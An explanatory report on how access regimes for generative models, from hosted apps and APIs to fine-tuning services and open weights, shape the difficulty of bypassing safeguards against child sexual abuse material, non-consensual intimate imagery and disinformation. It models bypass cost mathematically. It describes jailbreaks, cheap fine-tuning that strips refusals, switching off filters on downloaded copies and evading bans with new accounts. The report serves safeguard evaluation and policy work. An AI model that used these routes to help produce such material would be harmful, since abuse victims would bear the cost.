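# How access to AI models affects safeguard bypass for child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery and disinformation

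## Ways of giving access to a model, and which safeguards survive each

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request. Their developers usually forbid certain outputs, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and disinformation. NCII means sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from producing forbidden material or catches people who try to obtain it, and a bypass is any way of obtaining the material anyway. How difficult a bypass is depends on both the model and its access regime, meaning the terms on which people can use it. A company can keep a model on its own computers and answer requests, publish it as a file for anyone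 to copy, or choose one of several arrangements in between.

Suppose someone wants a sexual image of a colleague who has not consented, and can request it from the same image model by five routes.

In its own app, the developer controls every step between the request and the picture. It can turn the user away at sign-up, block prompts by their wording, train the model to decline, discard the finished image and close the account afterwards. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The company keeps the same powers, but it knows only the customer who holds the account and may know nothing about the person typing. The customer could also stop the request. Some companies also offer fine-tuning, which lets customers train the company's model further on their own examples. The company can reject the examples or refuse to switch on the resulting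 model, but the retrained model may decline requests less often than the original.

In the other two routes, requests don't pass through the company that developed the model. When a person downloads the model and runs it on a home computer, the only safeguards left are those trained into the model. When a third party builds an app on a downloaded copy, the app's operator decides whether to screen requests, and the developer may never learn that the app exists.

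### What people download, and how they change it

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine the model's output for a given input. Most AI-made NCII comes from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided at each step by the text of the request.

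Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than the original training. An adapter is cheaper still. In the commonest kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, a large table of weights W stays as it was. Training adjusts only two thin tables, B and A, and the software adds their product to the original:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 1,000, the adapter holds 20,000. The adapter is therefore a small file that people can share separately and attach to any copy of the base model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, class LoRA with the methods that make adaptation cheaper, sometimes with worse performance, and warn that these methods make harmful adaptation easier too. A released model modified in one of these ways is a derivative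 model.

### The ladder of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of generative systems into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research that the British government published in February, adds a separate level for fine-tuning through an API. Together they give this ladder:

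1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. App: people type requests into the provider's own product.
3. API: customers' software sends the requests.
4. Fine-tuning service: customers also retrain the model, but never receive its weights.
5. Open weights: anyone can download the model, run it and change it.
6. Fully open: the training data and code are public as well.

Steps 2 to 4 are hosted access, because the model stays on the provider's computers. The largest drop in control comes between steps 4 and 5. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, but the developer loses all these powers over any downloaded copy.

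In a staged release, the developer widens access to the model over time. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible sequence: first requests through an API, then fine-tuning through an API, then publication of some of the model's layers while the provider hosts the rest, and finally publication of all the weights. Until that final step, the developer can monitor how people misuse the model and return to a more restricted stage.

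Developers have staged the release of their models in different ways. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first. Stability AI began by hosting its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, which cut the staging short. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last.

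*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why the step to open weights differs in kind from the others. A model is both a tool that people can use and information that they can copy, and a host can let people use it without letting them copy it. Shevlane divides the host's measures into use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding it. Use controls do little on their own, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer avoided. Someone who also has the training data and code can rerun the training on different data.

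Publishing only part of a model does not prevent misuse. Microsoft researchers who worried about a chatbot's offensive output published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Shevlane also denies that GPT-2's publication was structured access, because the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

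Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, sort models into open and closed, and call the division "reductive, but useful". It is useful because whoever holds the weights has so much control over the model. But it is too coarse for studying safeguards, because "closed" covers both an app with no settings and a service that lets users retrain the model on their own data.

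Models described as "open" also vary widely in how accessible they are. The two open-weight language models that Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues compared each needed at least eight data-centre graphics chips to run locally, which cost $200,000 or more in early 2025, while some small models ran on a personal computer. Where a downloaded model runs also affects who could monitor its use. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a user's own machine, a general cloud service and a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer doesn't see the requests by default in any of these cases, but a specialised host knows which model it is running and could cooperate on monitoring. Solaiman and colleagues also count a simple interface as a form of access, and note that apps built on image models have enabled people with little technical skill, including minors, to create NCII.

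Some authors want policy to follow these degrees of access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risk in context.

### Safeguard layers

Safeguards apply at different stages of a model's development and use. Before training, developers can filter the data, for example by removing sexual images. Afterwards, they can train the model further to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, filters check each request and output, and account checks identify users. Monitoring detects patterns of abuse across many requests, and reporting passes the findings to the police or, for CSAM, to a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Patching repairs discovered weaknesses, and recall withdraws the model.

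The developers of two 2022 image models used these layers differently. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered both the training data and the finished images, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, asked for a verified email address, suspended suspicious users and kept updating the system. Four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and a filter that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off.

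The table shows what happens to each layer under each of the five routes. "Kept" means the provider controls the layer and users cannot remove it. "Optional" means whoever runs the model decides whether to apply it; in the last column, that is the app's operator. "Lost" means nobody can apply the layer.

| Layer | Provider's app | API | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded model | Third party's app on a downloaded model |
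|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Kept | Kept | Kept, but customers' training can undo it | Optional: lasts until someone retrains the model | Optional |
| Training to refuse | Kept | Kept | Kept, but customers' training can weaken it | Optional: lasts until someone retrains the model | Optional |
| Input and output filters | Kept | Kept | Kept | Optional | Optional |
| Account checks | Kept | Kept for the customer, optional for the customer's own users | Kept for the customer, optional for the customer's own users | Lost | Optional |
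| Monitoring | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Optional |
| Reporting | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Optional |
| Patching | Kept | Kept | Kept | Optional | Optional |
| Recall | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost, though the operator can close the app |

"Kept" means the provider can still use a safeguard, but it may fail to do so or do so badly. For example, users mass-produced NCII with xAI's hosted Grok image editor in late December 2025.

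Companies that host models routinely withdraw them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date for each model the company is retiring, normally with at least six months' notice for generally available models and less where safety requires it. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working when the base model is shut down. Most of these retirements make way for newer products, but a host could use the same mechanism to withdraw a model in an emergency.

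Hosts find it hardest to maintain safeguards when customers can fine-tune a model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on its Azure cloud. Before training, the service scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed a set rate. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Disinformation is not among the four categories, so on this description a customer could train a model to write it without triggering either check.

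*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) observes that examples with nothing overtly harmful in them, which screening may miss, can still shift a model away from its safety training, and that a provider who notices the damage afterwards may not know which examples caused it. It proposes hardening the model before customers get access to it.

In the column for downloaded models, data filtering and training to refuse count as optional because they are built into the model file and stay in force unless the user modifies it. They differ in how easily users can undo them. Tse and colleagues rate data filtering among the most durable defences for open weights, but *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* (Redmiles, Troncoso and colleagues, 2025) found that current methods of filtering out images of children gave open-weight models no protection. The field is young, and *Open Technical Problems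 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems.

Developers have tried to restore some of the lost safeguards. They can restrict downloads to approved people, which is a kind of account check, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because recipients can pass the weights on. They can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it. A platform that hosts the file can take it down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real barrier for casual users, but copies that people have already made remain in use. A host can attach watermarks and other labels identifying output as AI-made to everything the model produces, but a person running the model locally can leave them off, much as they can with filters.

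### Three kinds of bypass

Anyone who can send requests to a model can try wording them so that the safeguards miss them, so this method is available on every access route. It still works, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The type of access affects how many attempts a person gets and who sees them. A host can limit the rate of requests, log failed attempts, close the account and patch the weakness. On a downloaded copy, only the hardware limits the number of attempts, and no one else has a record of them.

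Changing the model requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which researchers used a commercial fine-tuning service to weaken refusals across a broad range of topics for $0.20. This route is narrowing at OpenAI, which closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from remaining customers after 6 January 2027, although its notice does not connect the change with misuse. Someone who has the weights does not depend on such a service, so nobody screens their training examples, and they may not need to train anything if a suitable adapter already exists.

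Removing a filter requires control of the software around the model. Users of a hosted model can try to get a request past a filter, but they cannot remove it. People who run their own copy can leave the filter out with little effort and without retraining the model. Tse and colleagues still see value in publishing filters with open weights, because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on.

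These requirements apply to the person who carries out the bypass, who may not be the person who wants the image. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of a model's developer, and argue that what these groups pass to one another matters more than the abilities of any one group. One capable team can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the modified model, which an ordinary user can then download or use through an app. If a customer removes the safeguards through a fine-tuning service, the modified model exists only on the provider's computers, and the provider can switch it off.

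## What a safeguard must recognise for each harm

An output filter can stop only what it can recognise, and the feature that makes an output forbidden is not always in the output. Redmiles and Troncoso define a concept by a property, such as being under 18, and a function L(x) that returns true if image x depicts something with that property. A filter that receives only the image works only if the forbidden content can be defined by a function of the image alone, such as L(x). CSAM comes close to meeting this condition. Recognising NCII also requires knowing who the person in the picture is and whether that person consented. Recognising disinformation requires knowing the facts, the author's purpose and something about what happened to the text after the model produced it.

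### Child sexual abuse material

United States law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A filter must therefore recognise both a child and sexually explicit conduct. Consent is irrelevant, so the filter does not have to establish it. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and All Tech Is Human, a technology-ethics group, use the term "AI-generated CSAM" for images made entirely or partly by AI. Company rules can also cover text. For example, OpenAI bans users who try to obtain fictional stories that sexualise minors.

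Neither "sexually explicit conduct" nor a person's age is always easy to recognise. Redmiles and Troncoso consider the conduct harder to define, and a filter that looks for nudity instead may flag a child's medical photograph. Age can only be estimated from a picture. In their tests of more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in ordinary captioned pictures, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child but also flagged 35% of those that did not. Human labellers disagreed about 63 of the 10,000 pictures in one test set.

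A classifier can also miss more abuse images of some groups of children than of others. When OpenAI released a CSAM classifier in November 2026, it included figures for different groups of children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rare step in the field. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Other developers publish no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better.

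Better age estimation would not settle whether someone who looks 16 is an adult, because an image does not show a real person's date of birth. A person invented by the model has no date of birth, so only their apparent age can be judged. A provider that blocks sexual images of everyone who looks under 18 will block some lawful images of adults, and one that allows borderline cases will let some CSAM through.

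Drawings and other fictional depictions raise a legal difficulty as well as a visual one. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline that finds CSAM online and has it removed, describes the law as of early that year. In Britain, one statute covers photographs and realistic imitations of them, and another bans possession of unrealistic images, including cartoons. US federal prosecutors can use CSAM law if an AI image depicts a real child, but must use obscenity law if the image is entirely synthetic. One district court held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of such material, though not its production. Forty-five US states have their own statutes on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM. The European Union had no uniform ban, and Europol said a 2025 operation against a group distributing fully synthetic CSAM was exceptionally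 difficult because of missing national laws.

A provider that follows the strictest of these rules everywhere needs a filter that recognises drawings. This seems feasible. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that an early tester found OpenAI's classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

### How a model combines lawful concepts

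A model trained without any abuse images could still produce CSAM, because it can combine what it learns about children from one set of lawful pictures with what it learns about sex from another. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated this kind of combination with harmless concepts. They trained diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none of blonde people wearing glasses. Given enough training data, the models could produce pictures of blonde people wearing glasses.

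*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) suggests why the ability can appear suddenly. In experiments on simple synthetic images, a diffusion model first memorised its training examples, then learned combinations increasingly different from them. Its success at a combination depended on its component skills multiplied together. Suppose a model renders each of two features, such as hair colour and glasses, correctly half the time. It gets both right about a quarter of the time, but about 81% of the time if each skill rises to 90%. These features are much simpler than the real case, which researchers cannot lawfully test in the same way, so the experiments establish the mechanism but not how easily it works for CSAM.

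A safeguard against child sexual abuse material therefore has to recognise the combination of children and sexual content. A filter that blocked either one alone would also block family photographs or lawful adult material. Removing one of them from the training data works, at best, until someone retrains the model.

Hash matching, the oldest method of detection, also fails on new combinations. It compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on any list. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* notes that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children now keeps a list for AI-generated CSAM, but this can catch only images that someone has already found. To detect new ones, a provider needs a classifier, which estimates from the picture itself whether it is abusive. Classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching. At one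 company that tested OpenAI's classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

### Whether synthetic images do harm

In 2018, a few years before open-source diffusion models made synthetic abuse images much easier to produce, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri considered who is harmed by such images if no abuse was photographed to make them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) summarises their case in two claims. The first is that material involving no real child may not be inherently harmful, and the second is that access to it might prevent some people from abusing children. Some population studies are consistent with the second claim, including one from the Czech Republic that associated wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending. If that claim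 were true, a safeguard that blocked all synthetic material could leave some children less safe.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply first that AI-generated abuse material very often involves real children. Offenders use AI to make new images of known victims and of children whose pictures they found on social media or took in public places. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained adapters on those photographs and shared the adapters for free. Adolescents make sexual images of their classmates. Extortionists threaten children with fabricated pictures, and researchers found this tactic in 11% of the financial sexual extortion reports where they could identify the method. This is the best-supported part of the reply because it does not depend on a theory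 of how viewers will behave. But these cases do not refute Moen and Sterri's argument, which they limited to material that involves no real child.

A realistic picture of a child who does not exist is a harder case, and the strain on investigators matters most here. Police who find such a picture must work out whether there is a child to rescue, which takes time away from helping children who are in danger. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that its analysts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the event never took place. This harm arises even if the picture has no effect on the viewer. Cartoons do not cause it, because nobody would mistake them for photographs.

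The evidence on viewers is weaker. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic material can make abuse seem normal, lead viewers to more extreme images and attract people who had held back for moral or legal reasons. They cite an anonymous dark-web survey of CSAM users, in which those who viewed more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. In another survey, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact after viewing CSAM. Both surveys predate the spread of AI images, and neither can rule out that people already inclined to abuse children also view more. The Czech study has a similar weakness, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out, because it was a natural experiment, not a controlled one. The evidence therefore doesn't prove that synthetic material either prevents or causes abuse.

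Ó Ciardha and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who call AI-generated child sexual abuse material harmless. They reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, in which a clinic measures the dose, because people generate this material in private, without limit and to their own specification. The material also tends to be extreme. The Internet Watch Foundation placed 65% of the AI videos it identified in 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Ó Ciardha and colleagues do leave room for research into carefully controlled synthetic material that neither depicts real children nor derives from images of them, if it could help some individuals avoid offending. Such control would require supervision, which is absent when someone runs a model on a home computer.

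### Non-consensual intimate imagery

Suppose a woman and her former partner each upload the same photograph of her and ask for the same nude edit. The model can return identical files, but the woman's is a lawful picture and the former partner's is non-consensual intimate imagery. No filter that examines only the image can tell them apart, so the provider must allow both edits, block both or obtain evidence beyond the image.

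Identity is easier to recognise than consent, but only for some people. A provider can recognise a celebrity's name in a prompt or a famous face in a picture. It can't identify a user's colleague by their face, and may not even know whether the face belongs to a real person. An uploaded photograph is a useful warning sign because it usually shows a real person.

The original photograph also helps a filter recognise edits that stop short of nudity. If someone asks a model to put a clothed stranger in swimwear, the result may look like an ordinary holiday picture. Whether it counts as intimate depends on the law or the company's policy, but a filter that sees both versions can at least detect that the model removed the stranger's clothes. A social network that receives only the finished picture cannot make this comparison. If the stranger is under 18, a sexual edit can also be CSAM, even if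 they agreed to it.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for its ChatGPT Images 2.0 model gives some idea of how much a provider gains by checking prompts as well as finished images. Testers used prompts designed to break the rules, and an automated grader judged 685 of the resulting images to be violations. The image check caught 87.3% of them, and the prompt check caught a further 8.8%, for a total of 96.1%. In a mode where the model reasons before drawing, the combined figure was 87.5%, although that mode also produced far fewer violations. The results cover every category of forbidden image, with no separate figure for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people). They may also miss the hardest cases of NCII, because an automated grader cannot determine whether the person depicted consented.

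### Disinformation

A safeguard may be unable to identify disinformation from the text alone, even if it interprets the text perfectly. A model might recognise a well-known falsehood, such as the wrong date for an election, but it cannot check a claim about an event that nobody has yet reported. The same false paragraph could also serve a novelist, a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda or a propagandist, and the filter runs before anyone distributes it.

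Satire contains false statements and may reach millions of readers, but its author expects them to recognise the joke. If someone removes the satirical site's name and reposts the article as news, it becomes disinformation even though the text is unchanged.

An accurate article can also deceive readers about its source. For example, a government office might publish one under the name of a local journalist who does not exist. The article is disinformation only if the byline counts as part of the content, and there is good reason to count it, because readers use a byline to decide how far to trust an article. The evidence of deception lies in who controls the account, so an AI provider asked to draft the article would have no cause to refuse.

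A provider has slightly more information about pictures, because it knows that its own model made the image and so no camera recorded the scene. OpenAI attaches this information to its images as metadata and as an invisible watermark. The label can show that a photograph of a politician is fake, but it cannot show whether a caption is true, and a nude picture of a real person is still NCII with the label attached.

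### What this means for access

The five hard cases differ in what evidence would settle them and who could hold it.

| Case | What the output reveals | What would settle the case | Who could have that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youthful-looking adult | Apparent age and sexual content | Proof of age, if the person exists | A host that asks for it |
| Adult editing their own photograph | Sexual content and a face | A match between the user and the person depicted | A host that verifies identity |
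| Swimwear edit of a stranger | Swimwear and a face | The original photograph and the stranger's wishes | The host has the photograph; only the stranger can speak to consent |
| Satire | False statements | How the publisher presents it | The platform that carries it |
| True article under a false identity | Nothing forbidden | Who controls the account | The platform that carries it |

A content filter can be the main safeguard against most CSAM. The same classifier would recognise the same picture on a company's server or a home computer, but whether the user can switch it off depends on how they access the model.

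For NCII, a downloaded model has no way to check consent even if its user leaves every safeguard in place, because it has no verified account to compare with the face in the photograph and no independent record of earlier requests. It can only refuse all sexual edits of people who look real or allow them all. A company that hosts a model can choose to collect this evidence. Requests from one account to undress 30 different women, for example, remove the ambiguity of a single request. Account history also helps with borderline cases of CSAM. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI now responds to attempts to find abusive material in ChatGPT with a warning and a 24-hour pause, and that repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. At one company that tested OpenAI's classifier, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

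A host's records can also suggest an intent to deceive, for example if a customer orders the same political message in the voices of 50 invented people. Someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no such record with a provider. But social networks can see which accounts publish the messages, when they post and how they are linked, whichever model wrote the text. Withholding a model's weights would therefore preserve less of the decisive evidence of disinformation than of NCII.

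## Measuring how hard a bypass is

If a filter stops 99 of every 100 forbidden images, a person who makes 300 attempts will get at least one about 95% of the time. The protection a safeguard gives therefore depends on how often it fails, how many attempts people get and whether they can change the model first. Redmiles and Troncoso combine these factors in a security game, an idea from cryptography in which a system is insecure if an attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning a precisely defined contest.

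### The security game

The players are the model's developer and an adversary who wants forbidden output. A round has four steps:

1. The adversary adapts the model, for example by fine-tuning it, or leaves it as it is.
2. The adversary picks a request and the model's starting noise.
3. The model produces an image.
4. A labelling function compares the image's properties with those the adversary wanted. If they match, the adversary wins.

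The type of access people have to a model limits who can take the first two steps. Adapting the model requires its weights or a fine-tuning service, and choosing the starting noise usually requires the weights.

The labelling function's criteria can be as strict as the adversary's. One person may accept any sexual image, while another wants a photorealistic one that resembles a particular colleague. Each extra condition makes a win rarer, so a model's level of security depends on the adversary.

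Ideally, no strategy would ever bypass a safeguard. Redmiles and Troncoso explain that nobody can establish this, because the theory of image models is too immature for a proof and testing cannot cover every request with every pattern of noise. They ask instead whether a given adversary can succeed in a reasonable time.

### The formulas

Let r be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − r, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one success is

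1 − (1 − r)^n

The number of queries to success, Q, is the smallest n for which this chance reaches a chosen level, here 95%. If adapting the model takes time t1, and producing and checking one image takes time t2, the total time is

t1 + t2 × Q

The developer chooses a minimum, such as 20 years, and the model is secure against that adversary if the total reaches it.

Suppose one attempt in four succeeds, so r = 0.25. Ten attempts give a 94.4% chance of success and eleven give 95.8%, so Q = 11. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, Q = 299. At 30 seconds per attempt, the first bypass takes five and a half minutes and the second takes about two and a half hours. When r is small, Q is roughly 3/r, so a bypass takes about ten times longer if r is ten times smaller. For a bypass to take 20 years at the same speed, a safeguard would have to reduce r to about one in seven million.

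Testers would struggle to confirm such a low rate. If 299 attempts all fail, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that r is below 1%. They also learn nothing about strategies they did not try. Redmiles and Troncoso therefore accept that a small Q shows a defence is weak, but doubt that a large Q shows it is strong.

### What each access regime must make large

When a provider hosts a model and offers no fine-tuning, t1 is zero. The total time is then t2 × Q, so the provider's safeguards must make Q very large. The provider can also slow people down by limiting requests. A limit of 100 a day would spread 299 attempts over three days, but it would also restrict honest customers.

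With open weights, a large Q on the model as released gives little protection, because the adversary can retrain the model until r is high. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts Q from 299 to 11. The remaining obstacle is t1, and Redmiles and Troncoso argue that a defence for open weights should make adapting a model about as much work as training one from scratch. Current defences are far from that, since Redmiles and Troncoso's own fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one data-centre graphics chip.

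Testing an open-weight model without adapting it can therefore make its safeguards look stronger than they are. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of publications by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, includes an example from October 2026. The institute found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

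A fine-tuning service falls in between. The provider can raise t1 by rejecting training examples, and can still limit attempts on the retrained model.

### Bans, new accounts and learning

The formula for Q assumes that the adversary can keep trying, but a host can close the account. Suppose each attempt carries a 2% chance of a ban, whether or not it succeeds. At r = 0.01, the chance that an attempt brings neither success nor a ban is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, so the chance that it brings at least one of them is 0.0298. If an attempt that brings both counts as a success, the adversary's chance of succeeding before losing the account is 0.01 / 0.0298, or about 34%. At r = 0.25, with the same ban rate, it is about 94%. Bans therefore reduce the adversary's chance of success most when other safeguards have already made success rare.

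A person who can open new accounts can undo much of this. With eight accounts, the adversary at r = 0.01 again has a 96% chance. Redmiles and Troncoso expect CSAM offenders to be unusually persistent, because they already break the law, may share costs with one another and may not mind waiting days for a result. The value of a ban against such people depends largely on how hard it is to replace an account.

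Bans are awkward to test together with other safeguards, since testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes two separate tests. In the main test, a red team (people paid to attack the safeguards) keeps its accounts, but each ban it would have received adds time to its score. A second team tries to get past the identity checks to measure how much time each ban should add. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that the second team could not use. In the example above, 299 attempts would lead to about six bans. If each replacement account took two days to obtain, the bans would add about 12 days to a bypass that otherwise takes two and a half hours.

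The formula also assumes that r stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is false if the adversary or the host learns. An adversary who studies failed requests can write better ones, so r rises and the true Q is lower than the formula predicts. In the experiments by Redmiles and Troncoso, software that revised requests based on earlier results cut Q by about a quarter. When a host learns of a weakness and patches it, r falls for everyone who relied on it.

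### Why violation rates are hard to compare

Most published tests report a violation rate, often called an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests that yield prohibited output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such rates may measure different things. In one published comparison on the same model, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers had generated 392 answers to each request for the new attack and graded the most promising one, but had graded a single answer for the older attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

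Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to one model 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 specialised methods on the same model, although the two studies used different graders.

An average can also hide large differences between requests. A violation rate of 20% could mean that every request succeeds one time in five, so 14 attempts at any of them give a 95% chance of at least one success. It could also mean that a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so repeating a request makes no difference. Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing how a model sampled its answers left the average for single attempts near 20%, but many more requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts, because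 requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

Graders' mistakes also distort the figures. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true violation rate of 50%, and an automated grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more violations by one model and raises more false alarms about the other. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a grader recognises every violation but also flags 2% of harmless outputs. A model with a true rate of 0.1% will then appear to have a rate of about 2.1%, and its calculated Q will fall from 2,995 to 142.

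Some test requests are not actually forbidden. One study reported violation rates above 80% for political activities on two models whose developer prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Tests for disinformation are especially prone to this problem because the deception is often not in the text itself.

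### Expert hours, money, skill and volume

Finding a bypass and using it can take very different amounts of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that works across a range of malicious purposes, for two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so a violation rate measured using them would have shown little difference between the systems.

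Those times are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute often found other safeguards much easier to bypass, so seven hours is no guide to the time needed for NCII or disinformation. Open-weight models took much less time to bypass than well-defended hosted models, but about as long as hosted models with weak defences.

The hours a bypass takes also depend on who does the work. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but one who receives a finished method may need almost no time. Automation can replace some of the expert's labour with computing. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

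Labour, computing and accounts can all be measured in money, but a low total may leave out the most valuable input. The fine-tuning experiment that cost $0.20, for example, also needed researchers who knew what to do. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching the market for jailbreaks. In their example, a novice has less than $30,000 to spend, and the developer buys a jailbreak on the black market if its price falls to what a novice might pay.

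The skill a bypass requires determines how many people can attempt it. Someone who cannot program may never finish a job that takes an expert an afternoon. Tutorials and ready-made services lower this barrier, so a measurement of required skill can go out of date even if the model does not change.

The volume of material produced measures the result of a bypass rather than its difficulty. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports that the foundation identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* cites the foundation's finding of 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on one dark-web forum in a month. These counts include only what analysts found and do not show how many attempts each file took. In a controlled test, volume can add to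 what the time to a first success shows, because a bypass that is slow to set up may then produce output very quickly.

Two invented image models show how the measures can give conflicting results. Model A is hosted, and its host bans nobody. Each attempt takes one minute, costs $0.20 and produces forbidden output 1% of the time. Model B has open weights. As released, it produces forbidden output in 0.1% of attempts, but an expert can remove its safeguards with 10 hours of work and $20 of rented computing. Each attempt then takes 10 seconds, costs almost nothing and succeeds 25% of the time.

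| Measure | Model A, hosted | Model B, open weights | Harder to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate as released | 1% | 0.1% | B |
| Violation rate after any possible adaptation | 1% | 25% | A |
| Queries to success at 95% | 299 | 11, after adaptation | A |
| Total time to a 95% chance of success | About 5 hours | About 10 hours | B |
| Expert hours | None | 10 | B |
| Money, excluding labour | About $60 | About $20 | A |
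| Skill required | Writing requests | Retraining a model | B |
| Average volume in the first 100 hours | 60 images | 8,100 images | A |

If the expert publishes the modified Model B, other people can reach a 95% chance of success in about two minutes, and they need only know how to run a downloaded model. Someone could also publish a wording that works on Model A 25% of the time. Other users would then need about 11 minutes to reach the same chance, and the wording would work only until the host patched the weakness.

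### From a measurement to a decision

A developer has to decide which of these measures matters before judging whether a safeguard is good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends starting with a clear requirement that names the people the safeguards must stop. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence with the help of third parties, plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

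The UK AI Security Institute divides safeguards into three groups, which correspond roughly to parts of the game. System safeguards lower r by making harmful output harder to obtain for someone who has access. Access safeguards limit attempts by keeping people out. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching, lower r again after someone finds a weakness.

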